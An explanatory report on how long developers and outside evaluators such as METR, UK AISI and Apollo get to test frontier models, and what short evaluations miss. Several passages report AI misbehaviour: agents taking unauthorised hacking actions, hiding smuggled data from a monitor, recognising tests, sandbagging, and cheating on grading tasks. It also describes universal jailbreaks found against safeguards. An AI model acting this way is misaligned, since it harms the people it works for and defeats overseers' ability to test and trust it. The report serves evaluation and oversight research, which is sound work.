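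METR has moved some of its effort away from individual launches. It lists two wider risk assessment exercises in 2026, one from February to March and the other from August to October. Both were part of its work on the risks of AI development inside companies, and both lasted longer than any single-model testing window in the tables.

Closely spaced releases may also limit the time evaluators have. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and METR evaluated both. If METR had spent three weeks on Opus 5.5, as it did on GPT-5, it would have had to start on the day Fable 5.1 launched.

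### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Almost no outside evaluation times are on record for companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. The only one in miclchen's list is Google's "number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from early 2024. There is no confirmed figure for any later Gemini model. The 13 days that Google gave vetted cybersecurity defenders with Gemini 4 Argon before its general release do not count as an evaluation window, because defenders with early access are customers using the model for their own work.

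Meta is not on the list. xAI has given METR access, and METR names it alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, but none of METR's published evaluation reports covers a model from xAI, Google or Meta. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to US government reviews before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*), but the length of those reviews is not public.

METR has published three reports evaluating models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, and marks all three "No company involvement". Its report on DeepSeek-R1 came out on 5 March 2025, 44 days after the model's release. DeepSeek and Qwen publish their models' weights, so outsiders can test them for as long as they like and with deeper access than they usually get from American companies. But they can start only after release, when a warning can no longer stop the weights from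 spreading.

Even a formal partnership with a developer does not guarantee testing before release. METR labels its GPT-4o report as done in partnership, but published it 86 days after the model's launch. Its first report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also done in partnership, came out 132 days after launch. Some of the work may have started before the launches, but the public had no independent results on release day.

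### How missing figures distort the picture

miclchen includes a model only if someone published a specific or approximate duration, and warns that the result may not represent the industry. The bias could run in either direction. Evaluators often mention a short window to explain why their results are tentative, as METR did when it wrote that it had done the work on o3 "over only three weeks". Short tests may therefore be more likely to appear in the record. Companies, on the other hand, have good reason to publicise a long test and keep quiet about a rushed one.

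Another problem is that the median leaves out models that no outsider tested, because they have no published duration. If it covered every release and counted these models as zero, it would probably be lower than the week or so suggested by the published cases.

Durations of outside testing are missing for most of the flagship releases listed in the previous section. Of the 13 releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2025, at most seven have one. That count includes the doubtful week for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumes the week for Claude Sonnet 4 also applied to Opus 4, which launched with it. For 2026, only two of 14 releases have a duration, and the missing 12 could change the median greatly. It would be three weeks if outside evaluators had three weeks with each of those models, and zero if they tested none of them.

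Some of the fall from seven in 13 to two in 14 may come from the list ending in April, rather than from growing secrecy. Two of the five flagships released between January and April 2026 have a duration, not far below the rate for 2025, and later system cards may contain figures that nobody has yet collected. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is firmer evidence of a decline in disclosure, because it omits the duration, which METR had published for earlier models from the same developer.

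### Why UK AISI did not test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, one of the most capable models, to a group of vetted US organisations without first giving it to UK AISI. *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, published by The Next Web, cites the Financial Times's finding that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable US organisations did get access.

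Anthropic's own documents are consistent with the report. The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has four headings for UK AISI's work, covering hacking ability, the strength of the safeguards, alignment, and how well others can monitor the model's reasoning, while the contents list of the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no headings for the institute's work. Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 and went on general release, so the institute could study the underlying model from launch day. However, it could do so only through filters that block much of the relevant biology and hacking work.

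Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. In its launch announcement, it wrote that it was working with the US government to expand access to more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This suggests that the US government was involved, but Anthropic did not say who made the decision.

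On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. The official also gave a simpler reason, "Because they're American companies", and said this was US policy for every new frontier model. According to Stan, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

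It is unclear how strictly the US applied that policy. A Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. US officials may have already finished testing Astra by then, since the stated policy only put American testing first. But Anthropic had also restricted the earlier Mythos 5 to selected US organisations after a US government review, and UK AISI could still test it. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, asks why Mythos 5.1 was different.

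Ticong also describes events that might have contributed, although neither side has confirmed that they did. In August, UK AISI reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions during its hacking tests, and Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In one run, an agent invented identities to try to get harmful code accepted into a real open-source project, but a human rejected the code. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking safeguards. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations while it tightened containment and monitoring. The pause might explain a delay to hacking tests, but it would not by itself explain why US organisations got the model and UK AISI did not.

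The British government avoided criticising Anthropic in public. The Cabinet Office told IT Pro that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with its industry partners, including Anthropic, and that no country could tackle these risks alone. Officials privately told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

Outside commentators disagreed about whether the loss was mainly Britain's. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and argued that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. If he is right, replacing the British test with an American one means less testing. The Next Web reports that Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more exclusions because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Chatham House's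 *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had argued in July that shutting out foreign safety institutes would weaken the evidence base without making the US better prepared for a crisis.

The White House request may have covered more than Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September.

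Even when UK AISI gets access to a model, it can have less time to test if an American review has to come first. For Opus 4.5, UK AISI started 11 days before launch and tested for eight days, while its American counterpart, CAISI, had its own one-week window. If UK AISI had had to wait for CAISI to use a full week of those 11 days, it would have had four days left. To give UK AISI all eight days, Anthropic would have had to delay the launch or hand over the model sooner.

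The US dropped its request within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, confirmed the next day that access would continue and said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. When asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", Stan reports.

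## How long do companies test their own models?

Developers rarely publish how many days they spend testing their own models. In newer system cards, they mostly describe effort, such as computing time or the number of testers. OpenAI spent about six months preparing GPT-4 for its release in 2023. In 2024 it ran its tests for catastrophic risks on GPT-4o in one week, and in 2025 some people testing new models reportedly had only days. These figures cover different kinds of work, so they make the decline look steeper than it was.

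### GPT-4 and the six months

OpenAI spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before launching GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and had tested some checkpoints earlier. One reason it gave was the danger of a race in which developers let their safety standards slip. OpenAI also consulted expert forecasters, who predicted that waiting another six months would ease such a race, but it launched without the extra delay.

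Testing took up only part of those six months. OpenAI also used the time to retrain the model to refuse harmful requests and to improve its systems for catching people who misuse it. In an appendix on exam scores, OpenAI describes a snapshot from 23 February 2023 as "non-final", so the company had at most 19 days to test the final version before launch.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside group whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help, and found them ineffective. ARC never had the final version. OpenAI acknowledged that the released model could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems, which might help it do this. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning (extra training on the task).

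### GPT-4o and the single week

The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had compressed a new set of safety tests for GPT-4o into one week. According to the article, the model was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Three people told the Post that some safety staff felt pressure to meet a May launch date the company's leaders had set. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process," and complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

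A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the tests took a week. He said this was long enough to complete them, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team's feeling afterwards was "Let's not do it again." An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

The team had also prepared for several weeks before the final model arrived. It held dry runs and scheduled human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

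This kind of preparation can legitimately shorten an evaluation window, because companies can hire evaluators and check that the software runs without the final model. But interpreting the results has to wait until the tests are done, and the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse them.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes the much longer outside red-teaming, which ran from early March to late June. More than 100 people, who together spoke 45 languages, worked in four phases. In the first phase, 10 people held short exchanges with early checkpoints. Thirty people in the second phase and 65 in the third tested versions with progressively better safeguards. In the last phase, 65 people talked to final candidates in real time through the iPhone app.

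Both accounts can be right. The Post described the Preparedness Framework tests, most of which covered text and images. The red-teamers concentrated on the model's new ability to listen and speak, and OpenAI held back some of the audio and video features when it launched the model on 13 May. It first released the new voice mode to a small group of users at the end of July, a month after the red-teamers had finished. Outside red-teamers therefore had nearly four months to test the model's voice, while OpenAI spent one week testing the model in-house for catastrophic risks.

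### o3 and the complaint about "days"

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported testers' concerns that the company was rushing. Eight people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some had less than a week. One current tester told the Financial Times that this was the time to be more cautious and called the haste "reckless".

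Accounts of the story compared the days that testers reportedly had with o3 to GPT-4's six months. That comparison is unfair to OpenAI, because the six months included research and retraining, while the days covered only evaluation. A closer comparison is the time testers had with the finished GPT-4, which was under three weeks. The complaint also doesn't apply to every evaluator of o3, since METR had at least 15 days. But the story had eight sources, which is a lot for a story of this kind, and OpenAI, in its reported replies, defended the shorter tests without denying that they had become shorter.

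OpenAI said automated testing had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

The critics had two further complaints that more automation would not resolve, one of them about fine-tuning. Testers can train a model further on, say, virology data to find out how dangerous it might become if someone else did the same. This takes custom datasets and outside experts, and OpenAI had reportedly done it only with older, less capable models. The Decoder points out that the safety report for o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, includes a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed standard for such work and that it followed best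 practice and documented its methods openly.

The other complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints rather than the models it released, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* lists a "near-final" checkpoint among the versions tested and warns that the production model's scores may vary. The company was therefore open about the practice, but readers have to take its word for how small the differences were. With GPT-4, the differences were large enough for OpenAI to say that ARC's findings needed redoing.

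### What developers disclose now

By 2026, OpenAI's system cards included some very large numbers, but few of them measured testing time in days. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, mentions a full suite of safety tests, targeted red-teaming in cybersecurity and biology, and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. The table shows how the kinds of figures reported have changed.

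| Model | What the developer disclosed | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration | Calendar time |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Over 100 outside red-teamers, early March to late June | People, calendar time |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Nearly 200 early-access partners | Partners |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated jailbreak search | Computing time |
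| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 74 hours of attacks by one outside company | Hours of effort |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | About 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of automated red-teaming; four private red-teaming organisations | Computing time, organisations |

There is no confirmed comparable figure for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 models.

A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. OpenAI counts in equivalents of the A100, an older Nvidia chip. The total doesn't show how long the work lasted. A developer could use 200,000 GPU-hours in just over eight days on 1,000 A100s, or in 20 hours on 10,000.

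The figures for GPT-5.6 and Astra don't show that OpenAI tested Astra less, either. OpenAI says the 200,000 hours cover only part of the automated red-teaming and include only the computing that Astra itself used, not the computing used by the models that attacked it. OpenAI also says its newer attacking models find more weaknesses with the same amount of computing.

OpenAI reported "over 700,000" GPU-hours of testing in the card for GPT-5.6's limited preview and said that it was still testing. It repeated the same figure in the card for the general release 13 days later, so readers can't tell how much testing it did in between.

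The four private organisations that attacked Astra's safeguards had more help than an ordinary attacker would, because OpenAI gave them a special connection to the model that showed which layer had blocked each attempt. None of them found a serious jailbreak, meaning one that unlocked behaviour OpenAI's policies forbid and left the model competent enough to be useful. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws), and the company added protections against them. Those searches could use the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, so a tester's access may matter as much as the time available.

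Astra's card gives the testing time for one outside evaluator, Apollo Research, which had three days and could read the model's reasoning for two of them. There is no confirmed total for the time OpenAI spent on its own testing.

Anthropic's cards give more detail about which kinds of test the company ran. For Claude Sonnet 5, released on 30 June 2026, Anthropic limited its chemical and biological testing to automated assessments because the model was less capable than others it had already assessed. It ran no expert red-teaming sessions or uplift trials in this area. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, Anthropic reports expert red-teaming and two uplift trials. The company's testing time must therefore vary a great deal between models, and an average across its releases would be a poor guide to the time spent on either of these.

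Small upgrades could get even less testing. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, its policy required new catastrophic-risk tests only if a model was notably more capable on automated tests or if six months' worth of improvements had built up. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so the automated tests the company ran were voluntary. Opus 4.1 came out only 75 days after Opus 4. The six-month condition was sensible because it would eventually require new tests after a series of small gains, even if they never met the capability condition.

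### Can automation replace calendar time?

OpenAI's defence in 2025 was that machines now do testing that once took people much longer. This is partly true, and a simple formula shows how far it goes. Suppose that people need *H* days for work that has to happen in sequence, and that the automated tests would take *M* days on one batch of chips. With *n* batches running side by side, the total time is

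*T* = *H* + *M*/*n*

If *H* is 10 days and *M* is 60, testing takes 70 days with one batch of chips, 16 days with ten, and 10.6 days with a hundred. Going from one batch to ten saves 54 days, but no number of chips can bring the total below 10 days. Whether automation can justify a much shorter window depends on how much of the work belongs in *M*.

Software can do a large share of the testing. It can replay every known jailbreak against a new model overnight, and OpenAI did this for Astra and found no material regressions. OpenAI also had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, and used another model to look for misconduct. That model flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious, few enough for people to read every one, while no team could have read all 54,218 between two releases.

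Automated grading also saves time. OpenAI hired qualified graders for the essay questions in GPT-4's exam tests. Because human grading was slow, it ran each question only once and did not experiment with the prompts, which the *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes as a limitation of its method. A developer that uses a model as the grader can repeat such a test hundreds of times.

But somebody has to discover a problem before software can check for it. While testing GPT-4o, OpenAI noticed that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice. The company then built a filter that compares the model's voice with the approved ones, and measured how often the filter worked. It also turned other findings from its red-teamers into automated tests. These later tests took little work to repeat because people had already spent months finding out what to test for.

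Known attacks also go out of date. On one fixed set of biology jailbreaks, Astra refused 97.3% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol, released less than two months earlier, refused 5.8%. OpenAI cautions that it had designed the prompts to beat its older models, and it ran the test without its production filters, so Sol was much safer in practice than the 5.8% refusal rate suggests. Still, a developer that reran only old attacks would not learn how its model handles new ones.

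Tests of a model's behaviour have the same weakness. OpenAI built several for Astra after it finished training the model. One followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the new test, a model was given extremely hard hacking problems, with an easier target planted nearby that it had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Spending more computing on the older tests would not have produced these results. OpenAI has not said how long the new test took to design, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company delayed Astra's release in August while it re-examined its safety practices.

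Even good tests become less useful as models improve. OpenAI has retired two of its prompt-injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time. It also replaced some tests of whether a model can speed up AI research, partly because it found that one included problems that were impossible to solve under test conditions. When developers release models more often, they have less time to write replacements, and the extra computing power they buy doesn't produce new tests.

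Reading transcripts is the other slow part of testing. In one test, Astra had to smuggle out confidential figures while a second model monitored its actions. The transcripts showed that Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had smuggled out the same figures, although the monitor caught Astra more often, which had looked like an improvement. Astra hid the figures in conspicuous blocks of code, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image captions. OpenAI concluded that Astra was worse at hiding the violation and no less willing to commit it.

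Another test checked whether a model asked permission before acting. Staff read the cases that the monitor had missed. In most of them, the monitor and the automated grader disagreed, but the model had not hidden any reasoning. A developer that relied on the scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion in both tests.

Automated tests can also go wrong without anyone noticing at first. On 22 September, 19 days after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected its scores on a health benchmark because it had run the test with the wrong settings. The mistake was unrelated to catastrophic risk, but a wrong setting in a jailbreak test could go undetected for just as long.

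Some automated tests are slow, and adding chips does little to speed them up. To find out whether Astra could attack well-protected software on its own, OpenAI had it search a web browser for unknown flaws, with up to 64 copies working together. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack. Experts then found that the browser version lacked some standard protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The experts had to supervise for safety and check the results throughout, but could not offer ideas. As models take on longer tasks, testing their abilities will take longer too.

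Expert judgement is hardest to speed up for the most capable models, where it matters most. Anthropic could skip the human tests for Sonnet 5 because comparing it with stronger models was enough. One of its automated biology tests also compares the model with 57 human specialists, whose work Anthropic can reuse without recruiting them again. Anthropic had no stronger model to compare with Mythos 5. It called one of its conclusions about how much Mythos 5 might help dangerous actors "a much less clear judgment" than for its earlier models. Running the same automated tests more times would not have made that judgment much clearer.

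The share of testing that people do can change. Developers already use models to invent attacks, simulate users and grade answers, and they may soon trust them to design tests as well. For now, automation gives OpenAI a good reason to spend less time on a model that resembles one it has already tested thoroughly. It's a weaker reason to give testers only a few days with a model that can do something new, because most quick tests are for things that earlier models did.

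### Late and missing system cards

The system card is usually the first evidence outsiders get of how a company tested its model, and companies have sometimes published it long after release. OpenAI published GPT-4o's card on 8 August 2024, 87 days after launch. The red-teaming described in the card continued until late June, so OpenAI could not have published the full account before then.

Several companies released models in 2025 without publishing a model card at the time. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and said it would not publish a separate card, because the model was not at the frontier. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card about six weeks later.

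A company that publishes a card late may have finished its tests on time and been slow to write them up, but outsiders can't tell until the card appears. OpenAI's reason for omitting GPT-4.1's card has some merit, because a weaker model adds less danger than a stronger one already on sale. Anthropic makes the same argument for running fewer tests on such models, but it still published a card for Sonnet 5 that explained which tests it had left out.

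System cards published on time can be incomplete. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and its system card on 5 February 2026, but did not publish its report on the risk of sabotage by the model until 10 February. Anyone deciding before then whether to trust the model with sensitive work had to do so without the report.

The cards also differ greatly in length, but length is a poor measure of testing. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* counted 153 pages for Claude Opus 4.5, 55 for GPT-5 and about 30 for o3 and o4-mini. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called that model's card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's. Sonnet 5's card runs to about 145 pages, even though Anthropic ran no human trials of the model's biological abilities.

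Long cards also take time to read. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the 200-page card for Fable 5.1, concentrates on what changed since the previous model because new cards now appear so often. Developers do the same when they test a minor update, and both shortcuts risk missing a problem that the previous model already had.

Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, checked whether outsiders could verify the cards' contents. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. The researchers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depended on private testing software, large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. They found similar practices at OpenAI and Google,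 but judged that Anthropic disclosed more than either about how its models compared with competitors'.

Simula was more critical of how Anthropic presented bad news. UK AISI had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older models to undermine safety research tasks. Anthropic included that result in the card, but Simula's researchers thought the company had quietly placed it under a reassuring headline. They saw comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

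## What does a short evaluation miss?

A short evaluation can find a dangerous capability in a model but can rarely rule one out. One working jailbreak, however quickly the tester found it, proves that a safeguard can fail. A week of failed attempts is much weaker evidence that the safeguard works, because the tester may have used the wrong prompts, made too few attempts or had an outdated version of the model.

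Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with one to three weeks of access can apply existing prompts, red-teaming methods and public benchmarks. These reveal obvious weaknesses and give a rough idea of what the model can do. Evaluators usually don't have time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build special tools for the model or rerun tests that went wrong. With longer access, they can do all of this and repeat tests often enough to get statistically reliable results. The researchers base these claims on published reports and discussions with experts, not on an experiment that gave evaluators different amounts of time.

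### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

Evaluators test whether a model can carry out long tasks on a computer by connecting it to a scaffold, which is software that runs the model's commands and returns the results. A capable model can fail a task because the scaffold handles its commands badly, so evaluators review the failures, fix any problems that seem to come from the scaffold, and run the tasks again.

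Suppose a model fails 60 of 100 tasks, and half of those failures come from the scaffold. An evaluator who has to stop after one round will report a success rate of 40%, although the model might have reached 70% with a better scaffold.

METR seems to have run out of time partway through this process with o1-preview. The model did no better than the best public model METR had already tested, but METR "could not confidently upper-bound" what o1-preview could do. The model had shown strong reasoning and planning, small changes to the scaffold had already raised its scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

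METR had more time with o3 but gave a similar warning. It estimated that o3 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people about an hour and a half, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*. But TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reported that METR had tested the model in "a relatively short time" with only simple scaffolds, and expected more elicitation to produce higher scores. OpenAI acknowledges that its own tests have the same limit.

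METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week, according to miclchen. METR's *Claude 3.7 Evaluation Results* calls the evaluation preliminary and reports that it failed to find "significant evidence" of dangerous autonomous abilities. That wording is suitably cautious, since a week's search could easily miss such evidence. If that week came after the model's release, METR's workload probably limited the testing, rather than Anthropic's launch date.

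Evaluators also have limited computing power. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability, it allowed the model up to 50 million tokens (small pieces of text) per attempt at narrow tasks and 100 million in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, performance was still improving at both limits. A longer evaluation would therefore have found more ability only if UK AISI had also allowed more tokens per attempt.

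Short tests can also overestimate danger. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's cyber ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that succeeds there might therefore fail against a well-defended company. Extra time would let evaluators check alarming results as well as reassuring ones.

When tests can't settle a question, evaluators rely on what they know about earlier models. METR thought GPT-4.5 was unlikely to pose large risks, but said in its post on the model, copied by Longterm Wiki, that this belief came mainly from its general understanding of existing models. It did not consider its own tests, or the results OpenAI had shared, sufficient to rule out every large-scale risk. This reasoning works well for a model that resembles its predecessors but badly for one that makes an unexpected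 jump in capability, which is the kind of model that most needs testing.

### Rare behaviour and models that recognise tests

UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which was long enough to measure a common behaviour. The model refused tasks in AI safety research 26% of the time, compared with about 60% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator can detect a difference that large in fairly few runs. Anthropic found an even larger fall in refusals on its own tasks.

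The institute also looked for sabotage of safety research and found none. That result is harder to interpret, because a model might sabotage work too rarely for the tests to catch. An evaluator who sees no sabotage in *n* independent runs can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, the model could still sabotage about one task in 100. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs.

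An evaluator with enough computing power could do those runs quickly, but they wouldn't reveal bad behavior that occurs only in situations the tests left out. UK AISI warned that a model might wait to misbehave until it was confident that nobody would catch it. The institute had tried only a limited number of sabotage scenarios, and people need time to think of better ones.

A model that can tell tests from real use poses another problem, because it may behave well only when it detects a test. In UK AISI's evaluation, Opus 4.6 was better at recognising tests than Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but less likely to mention them. When shown pairs of conversations and asked which one was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. Guessing would give 50%. Yet it mentioned being evaluated in just 2.3% of interactions, down from about 11% for the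 two older models. Anthropic's own investigations suggested the same pattern.

Apollo Research also tested Opus 4.6 but decided not to give a formal assessment. It received one early checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another the following Monday, leaving at most eight working days to test the second before the launch on 5 February. In preliminary tests it found no "egregious misalignment", but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much more about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop.

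To solve this, Apollo would probably have needed to create scenarios that the model mistook for real work, check that it had been fooled, and then run new tests to see whether its behaviour changed. Repeating the same tests would not have been enough, and the launch was less than two weeks away, which left little time to do more. In a statement it co-wrote for Anthropic's card, Apollo warns readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

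Oddly, the model often talked about being tested during Apollo's evaluation but rarely did during UK AISI's. The two groups used different scenarios and may have had different checkpoints. Whatever the reason, someone who had seen only UK AISI's figure would have got the wrong impression of how the model behaved in Apollo's tests.

*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic buried Apollo's decision as a "procedural footnote". That is a little unfair, because Anthropic gave the decision its own heading and described the testing as inconclusive. The more serious criticism is that Anthropic released the model without the assessment.

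Evaluators can sometimes reach a conclusion even when a model recognises that it is being tested. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 had a reason to score below 50% on purpose, a form of deception called sandbagging. It scored 99.6%, but in 52% of its answers it voiced at least a moderate suspicion that this was an alignment test, and in some it named the type of test. Apollo couldn't tell how far this suspicion explained the good behaviour, but still reported no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than the earlier models Apollo had tested.

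### Changing checkpoints and unfinished safeguards

Results from testing an early checkpoint may not apply to later ones, though sometimes they do. UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its findings seemed to hold for the final model.

After publishing its pre-deployment tests of Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI received a newer checkpoint, which became the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges. Anyone relying on the earlier tests would have underestimated what the newer version could do.

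Safeguards are even harder to test early, because developers keep adjusting them in response to what testers find. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, for example, its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak got prohibited answers to every malicious hacking request OpenAI had provided, and it also worked when the model was acting as an agent over several turns.

OpenAI then made several changes to its safeguards. But the version it sent to UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked. UK AISI also reported this problem, according to Digital Watch.

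OpenAI also ran other red-teaming campaigns with outside experts. It reports in the model's card that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity hacking jailbreak from those campaigns. The card includes no such claim about UK AISI's jailbreak. OpenAI may well have fixed it, but no one had independently confirmed a fix when the model launched.

UK AISI had enough time to find a serious weakness, which took six hours, and a skilled attacker might need no more than a day's work to find one too. But the institute didn't have a working version of the final safeguards. Rerunning the old attack on that version would probably have taken very little time, although looking for a new way past the changes could have taken as long as the original search or longer. It's unclear whether OpenAI noticed the configuration problem early enough to send a corrected version, but a few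 spare days before launch would have made sending one easier.

### When access matters more than days

Evaluators can't answer some questions by sending a model more prompts. For example, if a model fails a dangerous task, an evaluator who sees only the final answer may be unable to tell whether the model lacked the ability or failed on purpose. Reading the model's written reasoning can help settle this.

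METR had access to GPT-5's reasoning and used another AI system to review it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. It also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered questions on an "assurance checklist" as well, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. METR probably couldn't have gained the same confidence by spending more days with only the model's final answers.

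Information from the developer can reduce how much testing an evaluator needs to do. METR had already judged that further small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it was studying, so it asked whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was such an improvement. It found no changes to the model's design, training incentives or available tools that would alter the risk, and estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks about 2 hours 42 minutes long. This used the two weeks efficiently, but an evaluator who relies on such information has to trust that the developer has described the changes accurately.

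Deeper technical access can save evaluators time. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and an evaluator who can see those probabilities may need far fewer samples to estimate how often the model will give a particular answer. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies unable to offer a long evaluation could partly compensate by giving evaluators this kind of access or more information about the model.

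They also warn that time and access can't fully replace each other. An evaluator who can only send prompts may never find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, even with many weeks to look. And if hundreds of pages of internal results arrive two days before the deadline, the evaluator won't have time to use them.

METR had unusually deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its raw reasoning, but the evaluation shows that such access can achieve little when the tests themselves stop working. Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

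METR calculated how long a task Sol could complete with a 50% success rate and got very different answers depending on how it treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

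Counting cheating as failure could underestimate Sol's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a way to cheat. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The top of the resulting range is equivalent to more than five years of full-time human work. By comparison, the top of METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was less than five times the bottom. METR didn't consider any of the three figures for Sol a robust measurement.

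METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based largely on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. It had similarly relied on its general knowledge of existing models when it evaluated GPT-4.5.

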